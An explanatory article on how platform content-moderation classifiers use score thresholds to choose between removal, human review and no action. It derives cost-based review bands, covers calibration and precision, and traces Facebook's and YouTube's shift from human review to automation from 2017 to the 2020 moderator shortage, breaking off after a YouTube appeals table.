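# Classifier thresholds and the decline of human review in platform content moderation

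## How a classifier score leads to removal, human review or no action

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform and acting against the rest. People on early web forums did this by reading everything, but the largest platforms have long had too many posts for that. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures for Facebook in spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. Platforms therefore screen posts first with a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule. The classifier gives each post a score, usually between 0 and 1, and depending on that score the platform removes the post, sends it to a human moderator or leaves it alone.

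A threshold is a score at which the platform's action changes, for example from review to removal. The review band is the range between two thresholds in which posts go to a moderator. Whoever sets the thresholds chooses between two kinds of error. A wrong removal (a false positive) is action against a post that broke no rule, and a missed violation (a false negative) is a rule-breaking post that stays up. In the early 2020s Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, according to a figure it gave the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against its decisions. Even a 1% error rate would have meant a million mistakes a day.

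### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a video, such as footage of the aftermath of an air strike, the platform first checks whether it matches known material. Software reduces the video to a hash, a string of characters that identifies it, and searches lists of known hashes for the same or a very similar one. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) traces this kind of matching back to YouTube's Content ID, announced in 2007 for copyrighted material, and to PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse. In 2016 several large companies announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist content. A platform that detects a new image of child sexual abuse is likely to take it down at once and pass the hash to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation,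 so that other platforms can block the same image.

Matching software is very good at detecting whether two files are the same, but it doesn't assess what they mean. It applies the decision someone made about the original file to every copy, even if that decision was wrong. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had wrongly added to one of Meta's banks of banned images, which led Meta's software to remove it wherever it appeared. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

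The air-strike video matches nothing, so classifiers score it, perhaps one for graphic violence and another for incitement. A very high score leads to automated removal, with no human decision on the individual post. A middling score sends the video to a queue for moderators, and software also decides the order of the queue. If the score is low, the platform does nothing.

In practice, a platform can also demote a post, so that fewer people see it, or cover it with a warning screen. In Lykouris and Weng's summary of Meta's published methods, a borderline post may still join the human review queue after a classifier has removed it.

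Users can still report posts that the classifiers leave up. Platforms often publish a proactive rate, the share of actioned posts that they found before any user reported them. But a report doesn't guarantee human review. In a decision on three posts about the Gaza war, the Oversight Board describes one that had fewer than 1,000 views and a single user report, which Meta's systems closed automatically. Users then appealed to have the three posts taken down. An automated tool assessed the appeals, and Meta closed them all without human review.

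Automated systems can also reject appeals against removal. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023 concerned a real video much like the imagined one. It showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, and its caption condemned the attack. A classifier removed it from Instagram for graphic violence. The user appealed, and Meta's system rejected the appeal automatically because its classifiers showed "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. Meta concluded that it should not have removed the video only after the Board took up the case, and then restored it behind a warning screen.

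The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses, is one of the few error figures outsiders can see. If a classifier's score decides both the removal and the appeal, a low overturn rate mostly reflects the classifier's consistency rather than its accuracy.

### Prediction is one step, enforcement another

Meta (2022) says it uses two systems. One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. Separate "enforcement technology" then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers.

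Scoring a post is separate from deciding what to do about it because the score is a factual estimate that more data can improve, while the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. More training data can't settle what to do about a post that is 70% likely to break a rule. The answer differs between spam and death threats, and it can change overnight even if the model doesn't. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence that its classifiers needed before removing content from Israel and Gaza, which didn't require retraining them. The Oversight Board explains that this made missed violations less likely and wrong removals more likely.

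A platform can also reduce wrong removals by improving the classifier's predictions, since some come from bad scores and can't be properly fixed by moving the threshold. For example, a nudity classifier removed a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, although the image had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved how Instagram detects this kind of context. According to the Oversight Board, over 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send to human review 2,500 more posts that Meta would previously have removed.

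### Deriving the review band

Where should the thresholds sit? Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, F the cost of a wrong removal, M the cost of a missed violation and r the cost of a review, all in the same unit. There are three options:

- Removing the post costs (1 − p)F on average, because with probability 1 − p it was innocent.
- Leaving it up costs pM on average.
- Sending it to a moderator who never errs costs r, whatever the post turns out to be.

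Review is cheaper than leaving the post up when r < pM, which means p > r/M. It is cheaper than removal when r < (1 − p)F, which means p < 1 − r/F. The review band is everything in between:

r/M < p < 1 − r/F

If F = 10 and M = 20, a missed violation is twice as bad as a wrong removal. When a review costs 1, the review band runs from 0.05 to 0.90, so moderators see all but the near-certain cases. When a review costs 4, the band narrows to 0.20 to 0.60. It closes when r reaches FM/(F + M), here about 6.7. Above that cost, moderators review nothing, and the platform removes posts that score above a single threshold of F/(F + M), or 0.33, and takes no action on those below it.

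The upper limit, 1 − r/F, does not depend on M. So if moderators are reliable, a platform that becomes more worried about missed violations should send more low-scoring posts to review, but this worry gives it no reason to remove more posts automatically. Lowering the removal threshold requires another reason, such as a shortage of reviewers or less concern about wrong removals. In the Gaza case a shortage was at least part of the reason, since the Board mentions violations that might be missed where "capacity for human review was limited".

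Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for any classifier that may decline to answer, assuming all errors cost the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it: if an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the classifier should decline whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. Setting F = M = 1 and r = c above gives the same rule.

Moderators do err, of course. Suppose they get a fraction e of posts wrong, in both directions. A review then costs r + e[pM + (1 − p)F], and the same two comparisons give

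(r + eF) / ((1 − e)M + eF) < p < ((1 − e)F − r) / ((1 − e)F + eM)

With e = 0.1 and r = 1, the band shrinks to between 2/19 and 8/11, or about 0.11 to 0.73. The upper end moves further because a moderator who is wrong a tenth of the time will approve a tenth of the near-certain violations, at a cost of 20 each. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives more general formulas that let the cost of handing over a case differ between the two classes, and they produce the same two numbers.

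| Cost of a review (r) | Band, perfect moderators | Band, moderators wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.90 | 0.11 to 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.45 |
| Band closes at | r ≈ 6.7 | r ≈ 5.3 |

The 10% is invented, but a realistic figure would be well above zero. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, found disputes in about one case in seven. This suggests that a fair number of posts have no agreed right answer, though the figure isn't an error rate and includes some decisions made by automated tools.

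Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Los Angeles company Zefr, are unusually explicit about F, M and r in practice. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, they studied when to trust a language model's moderation decision and when to pass the post to a person. They calculated the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage, and the cost of an error as the revenue lost when customers leave because of it. On that basis, they set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. Such a calculation includes harm to the person whose post is removed, or to the target of a threat, only if that harm makes customers leave.

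A ratio of 0.64 is also high. With F = M, the band above closes once a review costs half as much as an error, so a calibrated classifier would send nothing to human review. Bachar and colleagues' formula does favour some reviews, partly because it adds a cost for each error that gets through and subtracts one for each error a reviewer catches. This counts each error twice in the comparison and makes review worthwhile once the model is more than 32% likely to be wrong, so reasonable-looking accounting choices can decide whether there is any human review.

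Wages are only part of r. Review capacity, the number of posts that moderators can judge in a given time, is limited, and each post added to a full queue delays the others. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the algorithm sends a post to review when the expected loss from relying on the machine outweighs the delay that the post would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. The band therefore narrows as the queue grows. They describe Meta's documented practice as, in effect, a policy with two fixed thresholds, which can overload reviewers during a surge of posts and underuse them in a lull.

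They also object to fixed thresholds because two kinds of post can have the same average harmfulness even though individual posts vary more in one kind than in the other. Reviewers' time does more good on the more varied kind, but a threshold on the average treats both kinds the same.

### Precision, recall and prevalence

Precision and recall measure how well a threshold works. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke a rule. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the platform catches. The table applies the bands for perfect moderators to ten invented posts, six of which break a rule against hate speech.

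| Invented post | Score | Breaks the rule? | Band 0.05 to 0.90 | Band 0.20 to 0.60 | Single threshold 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to attack a religious group | 0.97 | yes | remove | remove | remove |
| Slur aimed at another user | 0.93 | yes | remove | remove | remove |
| Racist caricature | 0.88 | yes | review | remove | remove |
| News report that quotes a slur | 0.78 | no | review | remove | remove |
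| Dehumanising joke about migrants | 0.70 | yes | review | remove | remove |
| Reclaimed slur between friends | 0.55 | no | review | review | remove |
| Racist insult, deliberately misspelled | 0.40 | yes | review | review | remove |
| Coded phrase for an ethnic group | 0.25 | yes | review | review | leave |
| Angry post about a referee | 0.10 | no | review | leave | leave |
| Holiday photo | 0.03 | no | leave | leave | leave |

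With automated removal alone, an upper threshold of 0.90 leads the platform to remove two of the six violating posts and nothing else, so precision is 100% and recall is 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 raises recall to 67% but cuts precision to 80%, because the platform also wrongly removes the news report. At 0.33, recall is 83% and precision is 71%. A platform that only moves its upper threshold can't avoid this usual trade-off between precision and recall.

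This example assumes that human moderators make no mistakes. With the wide band, they judge seven posts, and the platform removes every violation and keeps every innocent post up. With the narrow band, they judge three, and the platform wrongly removes the news report. When the band closes, they judge none, and both kinds of error increase, as the platform removes two innocent posts and leaves the coded phrase up.

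Violations are much rarer on a real platform than six in ten posts. Prevalence, the estimated share of content views that fall on rule-breaking posts, is usually small. Suppose one post in a thousand breaks a rule, and all posts get the same number of views. Out of a million posts, a classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts would flag 900 violations and 9,990 innocent posts, for a precision of 8%. This is why thresholds for automated removal have to be so high. It is also why Kayyali warns about platforms that call a classifier "99% accurate" without naming the measure, since a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of these posts.

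The share of content that is harmful can change which model is best. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. One small open model, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful items but wrongly flagged only 10% of the benign ones. When no more than 5% of content is harmful, it makes the fewest total errors of the six general-purpose models in the main comparison, so it is the best of them if both kinds of error are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, models that miss less are better choices.

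### What poor calibration does to the band

The derivation assumed that p was a true probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. Scores are well calibrated when they match the actual rate of violations, so that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 are violations. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, and calls that "impossible in practice". The requirement is somewhat weaker for a platform, which only needs to know which side of a threshold a post falls on. If the upper threshold is 0.80, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration errors change a decision only when they put a post on the wrong side of a threshold, which small errors can do only to posts near one.

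An overconfident classifier, whose scores are too extreme, sends fewer posts to human review even though nobody has decided to review less. In the earlier example, where F = 10, M = 20 and r = 1, the platform reviews posts that score between 0.05 and 0.90. If only 70% of the posts scored at 0.95 are violations, the platform still removes them all, at an expected loss of 3 per post, compared with 1 for a review. If 15% of the posts scored at 0.03 are violations, the platform leaves them all up, again at an expected loss of 3 per post.

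All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. They were open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, well behind the best of 2026, so the exact sizes of the errors may not carry over to newer models. Hu corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T to pull extreme scores towards 0.5. The best value of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the correction cut the average calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with T = 2.7 and 0.62 with T = 9, so a post that looked like a certain removal belongs in the middle of the review band.

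A model is good at choosing what people should review if its mistakes are concentrated among the posts it is least sure about. A low calibration error does not guarantee this, and temperature scaling does not improve it because it leaves the order of the posts unchanged. Hu simulated sending a reviewer the half of the items each model was least confident about, and measured the errors among the rest. The error rate fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo, which had a lower calibration error.

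A classifier's calibration also tends to get worse in a new setting. Half of Hu's items were harmful. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on such a set, and a platform then uses it where one post in a hundred is a violation. If violations and innocent posts otherwise look the same as before, then by Bayes' rule a post that scores 0.85 has about a 5% chance of being a violation.

The platform may not notice that its review band is in the wrong place, because moderators' decisions are its main source of fresh labels and moderators only judge the posts that reach them. Narrowing the band reduces the evidence that could reveal the mistake. In a simulated example from Lykouris and Weng, one type of post was harmful 95% of the time, but a simple learning rule kept sending reviewers a different type. Reviewers never saw a post of the harmful type, so the system never got the labels that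 would have shown that type to be harmful.

### Few real thresholds are public

Almost all the readily available numbers for the thresholds are illustrations. TSPA, the Trust & Safety Professional Association, gives the example of a system that removes posts scored above 0.99 and queues those between 0.8 and 0.99. Codemia's *Content Moderation and Safety*, an engineering tutorial, gives 0.95 and 0.30 as example thresholds for automatic action and automatic approval. Neither source presents its numbers as any platform's actual settings.

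According to TSPA, platforms might set a threshold by limiting the rate of false positives or by considering how much their reviewers can handle, so they don't have to write down F and M. TSPA also says that companies usually keep the details of their models from users so that rule-breakers can't exploit them. That is a fair reason for some secrecy, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell which type of error a platform has chosen to make more often.

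In October 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported some of Meta's actual thresholds. According to The Intercept's (2023) account of that report, Meta normally required 80% confidence before its systems suppressed "hostile speech", but had cut this to 25% for the Palestinian market. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* adds that Meta first lowered the threshold to 40% for the wider region, then reduced the Palestinian figure further when violent content kept coming.

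The formula for a single threshold, F/(F + M), roughly shows how big this change was. Without human review, an 80% threshold makes sense if a wrong removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, and a 25% threshold makes sense if a missed violation is three times as bad as a wrong removal. This assumes the scores are calibrated, which is doubtful here. The Intercept quotes an earlier audit which found that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, where the lowest threshold applied, than for other dialects.

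### Three ways for human review to shrink

A fall in the number of posts that moderators see can come from quite different changes, and they have different effects on errors.

In the best case, fewer posts go to human review because the classifier has improved. If it gets better at distinguishing news reports from slurs, their scores move towards 0 and 1, and fewer posts land in the human review band even though the thresholds haven't changed. Wrong removals and missed violations can both fall. An overconfident classifier also gives few middling scores, so it looks the same from outside. Telling the two apart requires an independent check of posts that the platform removed or left up without review.

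Reviewers can also become scarce, because a company cuts its moderation staff or posts surge. Then r rises and the band of scores sent to review narrows from both ends. If moderators are perfect and r rises from 1 to 4, the platform removes posts with a 70% chance of being violations instead of reviewing them, and three in ten of those removals are wrong. It also leaves up posts with a 15% chance without reviewing them. Errors of both kinds increase even though the classifier is no worse.

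The remaining possibility is that another model, instead of moderators, reviews the posts inside the band. The band can then stay as wide as it was or grow. Suppose a language model makes as many mistakes as the moderators did, 10%, but costs a twentieth as much, so that r falls from 1 to 0.05. The band widens from between 0.11 and 0.73 to between 0.06 and 0.81, so the model reviews more posts than the moderators did.

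That is an improvement if the second model's 10% error rate holds for the posts in the band, which are the hard ones. But a model trained on similar data may well misjudge the same reclaimed slurs and coded phrases as the classifier. If it is wrong about half of those posts, the expected loss from using it is the average of the expected losses from removing the post and leaving it up, plus r. That is never lower than the smaller of those two losses, even if r is zero.

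## 2017 to 2019: automated detection overtakes user reports

Human review expanded before it declined. In 2016 the vast majority of Facebook's removals started with a user report, according to Rosen (2021), the company's vice-president for integrity, in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. *Who Reviews Objectionable Content on Facebook* (Silver) describes how software routed each report to a team by language or type of violation, and a moderator then worked through a queue of reported posts one by one.

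By 2018 users were sending Facebook millions of reports a week, but the company's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) describes the share it could act on as "very low". Moderators sometimes lacked the context to see what was wrong with a post, and some users misunderstood the rules or reported posts en masse as a form of abuse. Reports therefore had low precision as a way of finding violations. Their recall was probably also poor where the only people who saw a post agreed with it, as with propaganda shared among a terrorist group's supporters.

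### Political pressure and hiring

After the London Bridge attack of June 2017, the British prime minister, Theresa May, accused internet companies of giving extremism "the safe space it needs to breed". Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's counterterrorism policy, was asked about this criticism in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. In June 2017, Bickert and Fishman (2017) also discussed Facebook's use of AI against terrorist content in public for the first time, in *How We Counter Terrorism*. Facebook faced separate pressure over hate speech. In 2018 it accepted calls for a civil rights audit in the United States, according to the timeline in its *Hate Speech* (2020).

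Google and Facebook responded by hiring. Google, which owns YouTube, promised to have 10,000 people working on content that violated its rules by the end of 2018. Facebook planned to double its safety and security staff from 10,000 to 20,000 that year, but had more than 30,000 by December and more than 35,000 by October 2019. Many of these people did not review content. Silver put the number of content reviewers at 7,500 in mid-2018, then updated the post in December to say that they made up about half of the 30,000. If both figures use the same definition, the number of reviewers doubled within months to about 15,000, including contractors. Lykouris and Weng cite the same number for 2023.

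Platforms that were investing in classifiers needed many more people because the early classifiers made the review queue longer. They flagged violations that nobody had reported, and somebody had to look at each one. YouTube's *More information, faster removals, more people* states that machine learning "actually means more people reviewing content, not fewer", because YouTube relied on human review to decide whether a flagged video broke the rules.

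Until 2017, Facebook's moderators did not have to record which rule a post broke, and the company relied on the reason chosen by the user who reported it. That year, Facebook began requiring moderators to label each violation. The labelling slowed them down, as *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report* (Schultz and Rosen, 2018) acknowledges, but it allowed the company to publish figures for each type of violation.

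### The first enforcement reports

YouTube published its first enforcement report in April 2018, covering the last three months of 2017. The company removed 8,284,039 videos in that period, according to Notebookcheck. Automated systems first flagged 6.7 million of them (81%), and YouTube removed 76% of those before anyone had watched them.

Most of the 8.3 million were spam or adult videos, so the total is not very informative about harder cases such as violent extremism. At the start of 2017, only 8% of the videos YouTube removed for violent extremism had fewer than ten views. YouTube introduced machine learning for flagging in June, and by the time of the report the share was more than half. The 8% figure excludes known videos that YouTube's matching software had blocked at upload.

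Facebook's first report followed in May 2018. *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* (Rosen, 2018) gave first-quarter proactive rates of nearly 100% for spam, 96% for nudity, 86% for graphic violence and 38% for hate speech. The table compares some of the early rates with those in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020).

| Type of violation | First published rate for a full quarter | April to June 2020 |
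|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 99.5% (early 2018, ISIS and al-Qaeda only) | 99.6% (all groups) |
| Nudity | 96% (early 2018) | 98.4% |
| Hate speech | 38% (early 2018) | 94.5% |
| Bullying | 15% (third quarter of 2018) | 13.3% |

Facebook's proactive detection rates for terrorism and nudity were close to 100% from the start. The rate for bullying was much lower, since an outsider often can't tell an insult from a joke between friends. Rosen (2018), in *How Are We Doing at Enforcing Our Community Standards?*, explained that Facebook often needed a person to report bullying before it could recognise it. Even the 15% that Facebook found before users reported it came to light during searches for other violations. The rate stayed below 20% until mid-2020, then reached 49% by the end of that year, partly because Facebook had updated the technology that detected bullying in comments.

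The largest change was in hate speech. Facebook later estimated the proactive rate for the last quarter of 2017 at 23.6%. The rate rose to 38% in early 2018, 52% by that autumn, 65% in early 2019, 80% by autumn 2019 and 89% in early 2020.

### What the proactive rate leaves out

The proactive rate covers only posts that a platform acted on, so it leaves out violations that nobody found, as Schultz and Rosen acknowledged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, nevertheless took the 38% to mean that Facebook had detected only 38% of violating hate speech. Two years later, Axios' *Facebook steps up hate speech crackdown, removing 22.5 million posts in Q2* (2020) reported that automated systems had caught 95% of "all hate speech" on Facebook's platforms before users saw it. Facebook had measured only the hate speech it acted on, and how much of that it found before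 users reported it, not before they saw it.

The second change matters because people can see a post for years without reporting it. Facebook removed 14.3 million items linked to ISIS, al-Qaeda and their affiliates in the first nine months of 2018. Outsiders had flagged only 41,000 of them (Fishman, 2019), which gives a proactive rate of 99.7%. Yet Facebook's quarterly figures imply that about 60% of the 14.3 million were old posts that it had tracked down with special tools. Almost all of the old material it found in the first quarter counted as proactive, even though it had been online for a median of 970 days (Bickert and Fishman, 2018, *How Effective Is Technology in Keeping Terrorists off Facebook?*).

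The proactive rate can also rise while a platform gets worse at catching violations. Suppose 1,000 posts break a rule. A classifier finds 300 of them, and moderators remove another 300 after user reports. The platform then runs short of moderators and removes only 100 reported posts. The classifier still finds 300, but the proactive rate rises from 50% to 75% as recall falls from 60% to 40%.

| Invented case | Found by the classifier | Found through reports | Proactive rate | Recall | Precision |
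|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 violations | 300 violations | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Fewer reports reviewed | 300 violations | 100 violations | 75% | 40% | 100% |
| Lower removal threshold | 350 violations, 350 innocent posts | 300 violations | 70% | 65% | 65% |

In the last row, the platform instead lowers its threshold for automated removal. This catches 50 more violations, but the proactive rate rises mainly because of 350 wrong removals. The rate counts every post the platform acts on, including those that broke no rules.

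Facebook's own totals suggest that hate speech did not follow the pattern in the second row. Facebook acted on 1.6 million hate speech posts in the last quarter of 2017 and 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020. Applying the proactive rates to these totals gives about 1.2 million posts that followed a user report in the earlier quarter and 1.1 million in the later one, while the number Facebook found first rose from about 0.4 million to 8.5 million. So the proactive rate rose because Facebook was finding more posts, while reports led to about as many removals as before. Recall must have improved unless hate speech itself had grown about sixfold or a large share of the extra removals were wrong.

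Outsiders could check neither of those conditions. EFF complained that the first report had no data on wrong removals, and Facebook began to publish the numbers of appeals and restored posts only a year later, in its third report. Facebook published no estimate of hate speech's prevalence until November 2020, when *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) put it at 10 to 11 of every 10,000 content views. Prevalence covers violations that Facebook missed, but it doesn't measure recall either, since it also falls when a platform shows borderline posts to fewer people. In the next quarter it dropped to 7 or 8 views in 10,000, and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021) attributed the improvements in prevalence mainly to changes in how Facebook ranked posts in its News Feed. When leaked documents later cast doubt on how much hate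 speech the company caught, Rosen wrote that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

The proactive rate also covers only how posts were found, so it does not measure the share of decisions that software made. Posts that software flagged joined the same review system as posts that users reported. For hate speech, Facebook's moderators made the final decision until the second quarter of 2019, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019). The proactive rate had reached 65% by then. Facebook was hiring thousands of moderators at the time, so the high rate did not mean that human review of hate speech was disappearing.

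Facebook's proactive figures also included posts found by its own staff rather than by software. If a user reported a whole Page and a moderator then noticed a violating post on it, that post counted as proactive unless someone had also reported it separately. Schultz and Rosen called this way of attributing reports "not ideal".

Facebook's outside advisers asked for better figures. In May 2019 the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of academics that Facebook had set up to assess its metrics, judged them reasonable but made 15 recommendations. Among other things, it asked Facebook to publish:

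- the split between automated and human action
- accuracy rates
- the posts it acted on as a share of all estimated violations, which is close to recall

Facebook agreed that the split might be helpful in future. It replied that accuracy was hard to define because reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts. This is a real difficulty, but it affects any measure of enforcement. Estimating all violations would have required a new labelling effort, because Facebook sampled views rather than posts, and many violating posts get few views or none.

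Facebook already had data separating the posts that automated systems had acted on from those that human reviewers had acted on. *Information quality processes for Community Standards violations metrics* (Plumb, 2019) describes how the company used this breakdown to check its totals, but the five metrics in Facebook's November 2019 report didn't include it. New America's *Digging into Facebook's Fourth Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2019) pointed out that Facebook also left out how many posts users had flagged and how many of those it had removed, which would have shown whether it was neglecting user reports.

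### The terrorism classifier of 2018

*What Are We Doing to Stay Ahead of Terrorists?* (Bickert and Fishman, November 2018) gave an early public description of a review band. Facebook had built a machine learning tool that scored posts for possible support for ISIS or al-Qaeda. Specialist reviewers still evaluated most posts, starting with those that scored highest. Facebook removed a post automatically only when the tool's confidence was high enough that the company expected it to be "more accurate than our human reviewers".

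This gives a formula for the upper threshold. If p is the probability that a post breaks the rule, automated removal is wrong with probability 1 − p. If reviewers get a fraction e of such posts wrong, the tool is more accurate than they are when 1 − p < e, or p > 1 − e. If reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, Facebook would automatically remove posts with p above 0.90.

The cost-based rule for fallible moderators gives the same threshold as Facebook's stated rule when both kinds of error are equally bad (F = M) and a review costs nothing (r = 0). If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the upper threshold drops to 0.80. Facebook's stated rule therefore left more decisions to people than a rule that included the cost of review. Whether the tool was more accurate than reviewers above the threshold depends on its calibration and on how often reviewers misjudged those posts. Facebook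 published neither the threshold nor the error rates.

Bickert and Fishman mention no lower threshold. If reviewers worked down from the highest scores, the lower limit was presumably wherever they ran out of time. More moderators could then get further down the list and catch violations that the tool had scored lower. The tool therefore made each moderator's time more valuable, which is another reason why hiring and automation increased together in these years.

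Facebook also waited to start the automated removals until users could appeal the removal of terrorist content. In May 2018, its appeals process covered only nudity, hate speech and graphic violence.

As evidence that the ranking worked, Bickert and Fishman reported that terrorist content flagged by users stayed up for 43 hours in the first quarter of 2018 and 18 hours in the third. They also warned against relying on such times. For newly uploaded terrorist content found by Facebook's standard tools, the median time online rose from under a minute to 14 hours in the second quarter, then fell to under two minutes. In the second quarter, Facebook had fixed a bug and introduced new detection systems, and it acted on nearly twice as much new material as in the first. Catching older or harder-to-find posts can raise the median, so a longer time may reflect better enforcement.

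Facebook extended automated removal to hate speech in the second quarter of 2019, but only for posts that were identical or nearly identical to content moderators had already removed, or that very closely matched a common attack. Everything else its systems flagged still went to a moderator, and Facebook's teams regularly checked the automated removals for mistakes. A year later, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (Rosen, 2020) announced that Facebook planned to remove more posts automatically so that moderators could spend their time on posts where context and nuance mattered more.

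## 2020: moderators are sent home and platforms make opposite choices

When Facebook announced that plan, it had already run its platforms for two months with far fewer moderators than usual. On 16 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, it said it would send home all contract workers who reviewed content, according to Reuters' *Facebook to send content review contract workers home amid virus concerns* (2020). Inter Press Service's *Facebook wants content reviewers back ASAP, slows return plan for most employees* puts their number at 15,000 or more. YouTube and Twitter announced similar changes within days.

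Review capacity therefore collapsed on several large platforms at once, for a reason unrelated to what people were posting. Each company had to decide what to do with posts in the review band that hardly anyone was available to review. YouTube removed many of these posts, accepting more wrong removals. Facebook acted on far fewer posts than before in some areas, accepting more missed violations.

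### Why moderators could not simply work from home

Companies kept moderation in secure offices partly to protect privacy, because moderators may see private messages, account details and images that nobody should be able to copy. In *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*, Google told users that some jobs "can only be done onsite", including those that require access to the most sensitive content or account data.

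The material also made home working difficult, because moderators who spend the day watching suicides and child abuse need support that is hard to provide remotely, and they may share a home with children. Facebook said that home working created "new obstacles in providing support to our teams", Adweek reported. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to keep paying contract moderators indefinitely if they could not do their work remotely, according to Axios' *Facebook will indefinitely pay contractors it has sent home* (2020).

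Despite these obstacles, by August Facebook had brought many reviewers back online from home and a smaller number into offices. By November most of them were working from home, according to a company statement quoted in The Week's *Facebook moderators say they're being forced to return to the office*. Yet that month CPL, one of the outsourcing firms that employed them, told Michigan Public (2020) that its employees' work could not be done from home. The likeliest explanation is that Facebook could move ordinary review to people's homes but not the most disturbing or sensitive kinds. If so, the shortage of reviewers was worst for the posts where a missed violation could do the most harm.

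### What the companies announced in March

YouTube said that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review, and warned that some of these videos would not break its rules. Uploaders could appeal, but would have to wait longer for an answer. YouTube also said it would not issue strikes for these removals unless it was highly confident of a violation, in the announcement quoted in Techdirt's *YouTube Warns That, Thanks To Covid-19, It's Handing Over More Content Moderation*. This was a concession to uploaders, because YouTube terminated channels that received three strikes within 90 days.

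Google explained that mistakes were to be expected because its systems were not always as accurate as human reviewers and it had deliberately configured them to identify content that *may* violate the rules. A classifier that feeds a review queue can use a low threshold because a moderator will clear the videos that follow the rules. If the platform removes videos at the same threshold without that review, it also removes videos that follow the rules.

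Facebook said it would prioritize imminent harm and rely more on proactive detection elsewhere. Zuckerberg told reporters that "we may be a little less effective in the near term" and warned of more false positives. Twitter likewise expected its systems to make mistakes because they lacked the context its staff could supply. It promised not to permanently suspend any account based on automation alone, according to a March report by Michigan Public (2020).

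### YouTube removes more videos

In August, YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explained that the company had chosen to "cast a wider net" and remove many videos that nobody had reviewed. The alternative was to limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations up.

In the earlier example of ten invented posts, a platform without reviewers that lowers its removal threshold from 0.90 to 0.33 misses three fewer violations but removes two innocent posts. The lower threshold is better in this example if a missed violation is more than two-thirds as bad as a wrong removal. It would compare less favourably on a real platform, where violations are much rarer.

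YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than in other policy areas, and removals in those two areas more than tripled. This fits the threshold formula for a platform without reviewers, F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a wrong removal and M is the harm from a missed violation. The threshold is lowest where M is largest relative to F.

YouTube removed a total of about 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, then a record. WARC, a marketing research firm, took a first-quarter total of 6.1 million from YouTube's transparency report, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the same figure. That makes the increase 87%. YouTube's announcement, however, says removals "more than" doubled, which would require a first-quarter total below 5.7 million. The table uses 6.1 million, and the lower figure would change the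 percentages only slightly.

| | October to December 2019 | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 23,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Overturn rate | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

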